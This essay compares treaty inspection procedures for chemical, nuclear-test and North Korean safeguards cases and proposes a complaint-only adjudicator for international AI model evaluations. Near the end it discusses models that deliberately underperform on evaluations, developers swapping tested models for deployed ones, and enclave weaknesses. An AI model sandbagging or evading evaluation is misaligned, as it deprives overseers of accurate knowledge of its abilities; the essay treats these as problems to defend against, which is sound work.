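Tucker gives three other reasons why a state might not request an inspection: the request is a political act, it can expose intelligence sources, and the accused state might retaliate with a request of its own. Any member can accuse any other, so a government with secret military sites has to consider what a hostile inspector might ask to see. The American official John Bolton complained in 2002 that some members portrayed challenge inspections as an abuse of political power.

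The evidence may also be too weak. Tucker's workshop used a fictional case in which the United States suspects a factory of making nerve agent. The evidence is an intercepted phone call about missing ingredients, infrared images of unusual activity at night, and a doctor's account of meeting a worker whose name she didn't know. This might convince an intelligence agency, but it gives inspectors little guidance on where to look in a 700-acre complex. Tucker considers a "smoking gun" unlikely in any challenge inspection and expects a pattern of discrepancies at best. The accused state could then present the inspection report as an acquittal.

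Doubts about the institution may also discourage requests. Asked why the United States hadn't requested an inspection, Bolton called the OPCW "a very troubled organization", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. That answer spared the government from having to explain its own reluctance, but an accuser does need to believe that the inspectors can do the job.

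Before 2002, the United States had repeatedly and publicly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States, yet none of these disputes led to a challenge inspection. These governments were willing to make accusations but not to have them tested. Weak evidence, protection of sources and fear of retaliation seem to explain this better than the political risk of making an accusation.

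States also have alternatives to challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes on Syria. Over the past decade the OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain under other arrangements. Bertha warns that each year without a challenge inspection raises expectations for the first, which makes requesting one even less attractive.

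Members do use a gentler procedure under Article IX, in which one member asks the council to obtain an explanation from another, which has ten days to answer. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that Mauritania, Chad and Benin had done this with Sudan, and that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain did it with Russia on 5 March 2026. Russia replied eight days later. France followed up with a letter in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), so the answer evidently didn't settle the matter. But governments are clearly willing to complain through the OPCW if the other side only has to reply in writing.

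### Nuclear tests: an inspection that needs 30 votes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, reverses the chemical weapons treaty's rule for stopping an inspection. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members of the Executive Council of the CTBTO, the organisation set up to verify the ban, vote for it within 96 hours of the request (CTBTO, 2022). An abstention therefore in effect helps the accused state, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty it would help the accuser.

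The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself before the vote, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. CTBTO's *On-site inspection* says the deadlines are short because aftershocks fade and some telltale radioactive elements decay quickly. The team can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, which the council can extend to 130. After a progress report, due within 25 days of approval, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it.

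The penalties for abuse are also more specific. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations, suspend its right to make further requests, or bar it from the council for a time.

An accuser under this treaty would have the big advantage of shared evidence. A worldwide network of stations monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles, and every member has equal access to the data. A state could therefore base its request on a seismic signal that everyone has seen, without revealing a spy or a satellite, though it may add its own intelligence.

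No one knows how the council would vote, because the treaty has never come into force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026 (LiveNews.co.nz, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). The treaty takes effect only once certain named states have joined, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that several still haven't. Meanwhile, the CTBTO trains inspectors and runs field exercises.

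This treaty also has a procedure for requesting an explanation, with a 48-hour deadline. Open Nuclear Network (2024) points out that this procedure has received far less attention than the inspections. Judging by experience with the chemical weapons treaty, it may be the part that states use most.

### North Korea refuses, 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. North Korea's inspection agreement came into force in April 1992, and in May it declared a small amount of plutonium. It said it had extracted all of it in a single operation in 1990.

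The inspectors' samples suggested otherwise. The IAEA's Director General told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that didn't match, which meant that there should be two more somewhere. The reason for looking for waste in particular is that a few kilograms of plutonium are about the size of a fist, while extracting each kilogram leaves around 200 cubic metres of waste (IAEA, 1993).

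Satellite pictures from another country showed two sites worth inspecting. One was a building that IAEA officials had already visited. Their hosts had described it as having a single storey, but the pictures showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. At the other site, someone was covering what looked like a waste store with earth and planting trees on it.

The IAEA first tried to arrange an informal visit, hoping North Korea would find this easier to accept. After two months without success, it formally requested a *special inspection* on 9 February 1993. North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the agency was relying on a third party's intelligence. The IAEA replied that calling a site military couldn't exempt it if there was reason to think it held nuclear waste, and offered to discuss how to protect legitimate secrets there.

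The agreement gave the IAEA less power than this suggests. Its articles, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), let the agency enter additional locations only "in agreement with" North Korea. If the two disagreed, the agency's Board of Governors could declare access essential and urgent and call on North Korea to provide it. The board did so on 25 February. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the inspection agreement depended. On 1 April, the board found North Korea in breach of the agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

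In May, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still didn't open the sites. A year later, it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented the IAEA from reconstructing the reactor's history, and then left the agency. A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze the main facilities, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The IAEA concludes that it could never verify the original declaration.

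The refusal gave the board clear grounds for finding a breach and showed other governments that North Korea preferred a crisis to letting anyone take samples. But it could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had, which was the question behind the request.

### What a treaty organisation has to ask for

In the 1998 exchange protocol, the developer can't block a complaint by refusing to cooperate, because it has already handed over its encrypted secret. North Korea had handed over nothing comparable, so the IAEA could demand samples from the two sites but had no way to get them itself.

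| Procedure | Who can start it | What has to happen before it goes ahead | What the institution can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve request in the 1998 protocol | Either party | The third party checks its records and the label | Recover the missing secret itself |
| Challenge inspection | Any member state | Fewer than three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours | Recommend measures to the member states |
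| Nuclear-test inspection | Any member state, once the treaty is in force | At least 30 council members vote for it within 96 hours | Suspend the state's treaty rights, recommend collective measures or go to the UN |
| Special inspection in North Korea | The IAEA | North Korea agrees, or the board calls for access | Find a breach and report it to the Security Council |

Under both treaties, the accused state has no legal right to refuse an inspection once it goes ahead, but it must still issue visas, open gates and protect the inspectors for the inspection to work. The 1998 protocol doesn't limit the number of days a party may wait for the third party's answer, but that answer settles the exchange. The treaties set deadlines in hours, yet a state that ignores them can still withhold the evidence.

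A challenge inspection also must begin with an accusation that names a country, a site and a suspected violation. This makes it much harder to complain early and without causing resentment than under the 1998 protocol, where a complaint doesn't have to blame anyone.

### Reading a record with almost no complaints

A lack of complaints is harder to interpret under a weapons treaty than under an exchange protocol, where it may mean that the protocol is working perfectly. An evaluator knows at once if it doesn't receive the promised statement, but a state may not know that its neighbour has hidden a stock of nerve agent.

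For this reason, none of the three procedures depends on complaints alone. The IAEA became suspicious because its inspectors were already taking samples in North Korea. The test-ban treaty has a network of monitoring stations, and the OPCW has declarations and routine visits, including 14 in 2025 to facilities for chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China. An adjudicator that only waited for complaints could handle a missing document, but would probably never hear about a developer that had quietly swapped one model for another.

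Syria shows how much even routine inspections can miss. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals removed from the country. Syria had never declared the munitions that inspectors found in 2026. A challenge inspection could in principle have reached such sites years earlier, if another state had known where to send inspectors and been willing to request one. The inspectors eventually gained access with the support of Syria's new authorities.

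No challenge inspection has ever taken place, so nobody knows whether the council would make a decision within 12 hours, or whether an accused state would really let inspectors in after 108 hours. The IAEA's experience in North Korea is a single, extreme case, since few disputes over a model's score are likely to end with a country leaving a treaty. Complaints about evaluations might be more common because less depends on each one.

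An unused procedure also takes work to maintain. In May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about which radio frequencies a team could use. OPCW staff normally have to leave after seven years, so the organisation keeps training new people for a type of inspection that none of their predecessors has carried out. A 2024 decision does allow it to rehire former inspectors.

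## A complaint-only adjudicator for international model evaluations

No published proposal seems to describe an institution that settles disputes over AI evaluations and acts only when someone complains. The design here is therefore original, though it combines published protocols, treaty procedures and proposals for verifying AI agreements. Nobody has built it or proved it secure, and some of its parts don't exist yet.

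### What existing proposals offer

Proposals for checking AI agreements between countries often involve the checker in every test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards AI that far surpasses humans. The treaty's technical body would test models itself, at its own facilities or at data centres it monitors, and member states would normally get a summary at most.

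The draft treaty also has a complaints procedure modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. The complainant can then take the complaint to an executive council. If the council agrees by consensus to an inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

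Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set three conditions for testing another country's model. The evaluator must have the right model, both sides' secrets must stay safe, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. They consider the first two nearly solved in theory, but doubt that current chips could keep out a determined government. They note that Nvidia didn't design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks.

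*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for this doubt. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD enclaves and related technology. Many hardware flaws are impossible to patch, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 processors would cost about $120 billion. Allen and colleagues add that a chip maker working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips still need research and development before governments can rely on them.

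Baker and colleagues' alternative is a *trusted cluster*, a small set of computers in a building that both sides guard. The inspecting party supplies and operates the machines, so it knows that they run the right software. The inspected party controls what leaves the building by watching every cable, searching staff on their way out, and possibly lining the room with metal to block radio signals. Very little information needs to get out, perhaps only "pass" or "fail".

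Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would prefer inspections by a trusted third party, but think it extremely difficult to find one that all major powers would accept. They instead propose placing a small open-source processor between each AI chip and the outside world, inside a case that erases the processor's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. In a follow-up report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs could each supply one such processor, and that the device would lock if their outputs differed. Other countries could then trust the device as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude.

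A complaint-only adjudicator would need much less special hardware. Routine tests could run in ordinary enclaves, as in the 2026 pilot, and the adjudicator could keep one trusted cluster for disputes. A government could still break into an ordinary enclave during a routine test and copy the weights or the questions, so states might insist on better hardware for their most sensitive tests. The largest models also don't fit on a single chip, and Trask and colleagues leave multi-machine enclaves to future work.

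### From agreement to ruling

Suppose a government institute in one country wants to test a model from another country on 100 hacking tasks.

1. **Agreement.** The two sides name the model, the test, the format of the result and every deadline. They also choose a host for the enclave and list what the adjudicator may see after each kind of complaint.
2. **Commitments.** The developer commits to its weights and code, and the evaluator to its tasks and grading software. Each signs the other's commitment. Neither sends anything to the adjudicator.
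3. **Upload.** Both load their files into the enclave. The developer adds a signed statement that these are the weights it deploys.
4. **Run.** The enclave publishes a start record with both commitments, runs the test, and publishes an end record.
5. **Package.** The enclave puts the score report and the developer's statement into one package and encrypts it twice. The inner layer uses a key that both sides know and the adjudicator doesn't. The enclave splits the key to the outer layer into two halves and gives one to each side. It also attaches a full copy of that key, encrypted for the adjudicator.
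6. **Direct exchange.** The two sides swap halves, and each opens the package.
7. **Challenge window.** Either side has 14 days to dispute the contents.
8. **Complaint and ruling.** If someone complains, the adjudicator gives one of a few fixed answers and signs it.

If the evaluator withholds its half of the key, the developer sends the package to the adjudicator, which removes the outer layer and sends the result to both sides. The inner layer prevents the adjudicator from reading the contents. Sending the package to both sides matters if the host let only one copy out of the enclave.

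Nobody can cancel after the run has ended, so the adjudicator gives the same answer no matter who asks or how late, and it doesn't need the abort records that the 1998 protocol depends on. Neither side has an advantage at this stage, because a party that stays silent can only cause delay. During the run, though, the host can still stop the test.

The procedure is simple because it relies on the enclave for guarantees that the 1998 protocol gets from mathematics. If the enclave has a flaw, the package might contain useless data, or one side might read it early. Formal analysis found errors in several older protocols that had looked sound, so this one would also need formal analysis before anyone relied on it.

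It also requires software to grade the answers inside the enclave. If people grade them, as AVERI's staff did in the pilot, the report doesn't exist when the run ends, so the two sides would need a separate exchange for it.

The agreement in step 1 would probably take the most work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has written about testing whole AI systems as opposed to bare models, and the two sides would have to choose which to test. They would also have to make the run repeatable. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why the same model may answer the same question differently. Besides randomness and rounding, one reason is that some models send each question to one of several specialised subnetworks, or experts, and may use a different expert if the first is busy with other questions in the batch. Rerunning one task later would then require the entire original batch, which would expose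 more of the evaluator's tasks. The sides could avoid this by running each task alone, but the test would be slower.

Both sides must keep their files until the challenge window closes. This should cost little, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a large model processes adds around 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running it.

### What each complaint would reveal

| Complaint | Evidence required | What the adjudicator sees | Remedy | Remaining gap |
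|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result withheld | The package and the end record | The case number and a package it can't read | Remove the outer layer and send the package to both sides | The package may never have left the enclave |
| Run stopped | A start record without an end record | The commitments, the times and the host's logs | Order a rerun with a neutral host; after a second stop, announce that the test didn't finish | A crash and sabotage can look the same |
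| Wrong model | The developer's statement, and answers from the deployed model that don't fit the tested one | Those answers, and whether the deployed weights match the commitment | Void the statement and require a new test | The developer may serve the tested model to suspected testers and another to everyone else |
| Wrong output | The report and the numbers of the disputed tasks | Whether a sample of answers and grades comes out the same in the trusted cluster | Correct the report or void it | Both machines may share a fault |
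| Unsound test | The agreement and a written argument | Documents, and perhaps a few sample questions | Attach both sides' arguments to the report | No rerun can show who is right |

The adjudicator has no routine access to weights or test questions, and it sees nothing secret when a complaint is about a withheld result. When a complaint is about a wrong output, however, the developer's weights and some of the evaluator's tasks go onto machines that the adjudicator operates. The developer's guards at the exits are meant to keep the weights from leaving, and the evaluator would want its own guards there to protect its tasks.

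Some developers, and probably most armed forces, would never accept this. They could join only for complaints about withheld results and stopped runs. Their reports should state that nobody may check the outputs, so readers don't assume more protection than there is.

A wrong-model complaint may be hard to define even if the developer cooperates. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model after outside evaluators test it and before customers get it. An exact hash would treat a model with a small safety fix as a different model. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by no more than the sides agreed. They say that making such records secure enough for this purpose is still an unsolved problem.

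### A year with four complaints

Suppose the adjudicator's members carry out 200 evaluations a year, each with 100 tasks, and 2 percent of the evaluations lead to a complaint. Of these four hypothetical complaints, two are about withheld results, one is about a stopped run, and one is about a wrong output.

The complaint-only adjudicator would handle four of the 200 evaluations. In two, it would open a package that it can't read; in the third, it would send the test to a new host; and in the fourth, it would rerun a few tasks. An adjudicator that ran every test itself, like the technical body in the draft treaty, would handle all 200 evaluations and their 20,000 tasks.

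Complaints wouldn't arrive evenly, though. With a 14-day challenge window, about eight evaluations are open to challenge at any time. If researchers announced a serious flaw in a widely used enclave chip, the adjudicator could receive complaints about all eight in a week, twice its normal total for the year. It would need standby staff or the right to extend deadlines.

The wrong-output complaint could be the earlier dispute, in which the report states that a model solved 40 of 100 tasks and the developer believes it solved 25.

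| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both sides open the package and read the score |
| 3 | The developer complains and submits the report and the signed commitments |
| 4 | The adjudicator checks that the file is complete and notifies the evaluator |
| 5 | The evaluator acknowledges the complaint |
| 9 | The evaluator's explanation is due; if it has found its own mistake, the case ends here |
| 10 | The two sides jointly draw ten of the 40 tasks that the report lists as solved |
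| 11 | The developer loads its weights into the trusted cluster, and the evaluator loads the ten tasks |
| 12 | The adjudicator reruns the tasks and compares the answers and grades with the report |
| 13 | Both sides read the draft ruling and mark anything confidential |
| 14 | The adjudicator signs the ruling, and both sides watch it erase the cluster |

Ten tasks are enough because the two sides' scores are so far apart. If the developer is right, at least 15 of the 40 tasks listed as solved are wrong. The chance that ten randomly chosen tasks would include none of these is about 0.4 percent. If all ten match the report, the adjudicator can reject the developer's figure with some confidence. If one doesn't match, the report contains an error, but the true score could still be 39, so the adjudicator would have to rerun more tasks. A dispute over 40 versus 38 would also need a much larger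 sample.

The eleven days from complaint to ruling would be too long if the developer releases its model on day 5. The agreement could let either side publish the score immediately, marked as disputed, so that the developer couldn't use a complaint to hide a bad score until after the launch.

### Objections

A government might complain in order to learn secrets, but the short list of possible answers limits how much each ruling can reveal. A ruling with four possible outcomes conveys at most two bits, while a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion, so stealing a model through rulings is hopeless. A few bits could still reveal something valuable about the test, such as whether a new training method works on a particular task. A written explanation would reveal much more, so the adjudicator should keep its reasons short.

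Each rerun also brings secrets into a building where someone might steal them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits challenge inspections to 20 a year on any party's territory. An adjudicator could cap reruns similarly, and could charge the complainant if a rerun confirms the report. Complaints about withheld results should stay free, because the two sides are supposed to make them early and without blaming anyone.

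The opposite problem is that nobody complains. States have never used the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections, partly because requesting one means publicly accusing another state. In the simplest cases, software can avoid this by automatically sending the package to the adjudicator if the other half of the key hasn't arrived after, say, 48 hours, so no minister has to decide whether to accuse another country. But an evaluator that suspects it was given the wrong model still has to complain, and may keep quiet because it wants to test the developer's next model.

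A lack of complaints would be informative. If each evaluation had a 2 percent chance of going wrong and someone always complained when one did, a year of 200 evaluations would pass without a complaint less than 2 percent of the time. After such a year, members should ask whether evaluations are going unusually well or people are afraid to complain.

Complaints can't reveal a model swap that the evaluator never notices, but random checks could. Suppose the adjudicator picks ten of the 200 evaluations at random each year and compares the deployed weights with the commitment. If developers had swapped the model in 20 cases, the ten checks would include at least one about two times in three. The adjudicator would no longer be strictly complaint-only, but it would still stay out of more than 90 percent of evaluations.

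Employees may know about a swap that no test would reveal. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to short private meetings in a building that the inspectors control. If everyone goes and every visit lasts the same amount of time, the company can't tell who reported something. An adjudicator could treat such a report as a complaint.

The evaluator and the developer may also cheat together. If both want a flattering score, they can agree on an easy test, and neither will complain. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) studies when participants in an exchange have reason to stay honest. In its example, Alice, Bob and Charlie trade with one another indefinitely. If Charlie helps Alice cheat Bob, Bob stops trading with both of them, so Charlie loses a partner and gains nothing.

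This works because Bob notices the fraud and can retaliate. When a flattering score misleads the public, people usually can't do either. The adjudicator could let any member state complain about a published report, even if it took no part in the test, and could assign evaluators by lot so that developers don't choose their own. Neither measure helps much if governments are colluding too. Two rival powers might both prefer a lenient test that lets both their models onto the market.

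A model that deliberately underperforms is a harder problem, because its score can mislead even when every step of the procedure goes as agreed. According to Petrie and colleagues, making evaluations robust against models trained to do badly on them is a very difficult open problem. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced system.

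The agreement could give the evaluator more than a list of answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that good evaluations may require training the model further or inspecting its internal workings. They also raise the idea of an AI "evaluations bot" that both countries would build together and trust to do this work without leaking secrets. Until such a bot exists, the adjudicator should certify only that a test went as agreed, and should not certify that a model is safe.

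The adjudicator's decryption key would be an obvious target for theft, but the inner layer of encryption would still keep outsiders from reading a stolen package. A developer that stole the key could read its score early but couldn't stop the evaluator from getting the report. The damage would be worse if the thief also had the inner key. The adjudicator could use a new decryption key every month and destroy the old one after the last deadline, so that one theft would expose about 17 packages instead of 200. It could also divide each key among several institutions. They wouldn't have to agree on whether a finished run was cancelled, which was the main difficulty with divided arbiters, because nobody can cancel a finished run.

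The key that signs rulings needs separate protection, because anyone who steals it can forge a ruling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that some of an enclave's encryption is built into the chip, so if researchers eventually break that encryption method, the owner has to replace the hardware.

Finally, a developer or its government may ignore a ruling. The adjudicator can on its own open a package, void a report or announce that a test didn't finish, but it can't make a developer load its weights into the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to unclear evidence: a request for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, a demand to switch off computing clusters, and partial penalties. Most of these need governments willing to act.

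Market access may be a more practical incentive in commercial disputes. If regulators allowed only models with a valid report onto the market, a developer that refused a rerun would lose customers. That rule wouldn't affect a model that an army uses in secret.

### Who could run it

The adjudicator would need a secure building, the technical skill to rerun a frontier model, and the trust of countries that don't trust each other. Much of the skill already exists in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain's AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

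China isn't a member of the network, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to accept it as a neutral judge. Several member institutes also test models themselves, so they would sometimes judge a colleague's work. The network may be more useful for writing the standard agreement. In 2026, it completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers how to choose tests, record settings, score answers and keep logs.

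The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about an arrangement like this. Roytburg (2026) reported in September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

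The US and Chinese governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", or SI, and China's State Council calls it AI. The governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange was due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

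Neither announcement mentions evaluations. A channel for incidents could deliver a complaint quickly, but a separate adjudicator would have to judge it. If the two governments negotiated over evaluations, they would also have to decide whether an unexpected test result counts as an incident.

The technical body in the draft treaty would include China and have its own laboratories. But the draft also requires it to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Korean developer could hardly trust it with confidential results. An adjudicator with the same staff would need a rule that even its most powerful members see only the rulings.

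Two rivals could also set up a panel for each dispute, as companies do in commercial arbitration. Each side would name one institution, and those two would choose a third. This requires less trust in any one organisation, but choosing the panel could take longer than the whole timetable above, so members would have to choose it in advance. A standing body would also have more to lose from a dishonest ruling. Brice and colleagues give the example of a ride-sharing app, which drivers and passengers rely on because they know dishonesty would ruin its business.

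Governments could begin with a service that handles only complaints about withheld results. It would not need weights, test questions or a trusted cluster, and two institutes could try it on a model that anyone can download. They would learn whether staff in both countries send a complaint when the deadline passes, and whether the adjudicator answers within a day. A service for wrong-output complaints would need the trusted cluster first, and the two sides would have to agree on who builds it, whose chips it uses and which country hosts it.
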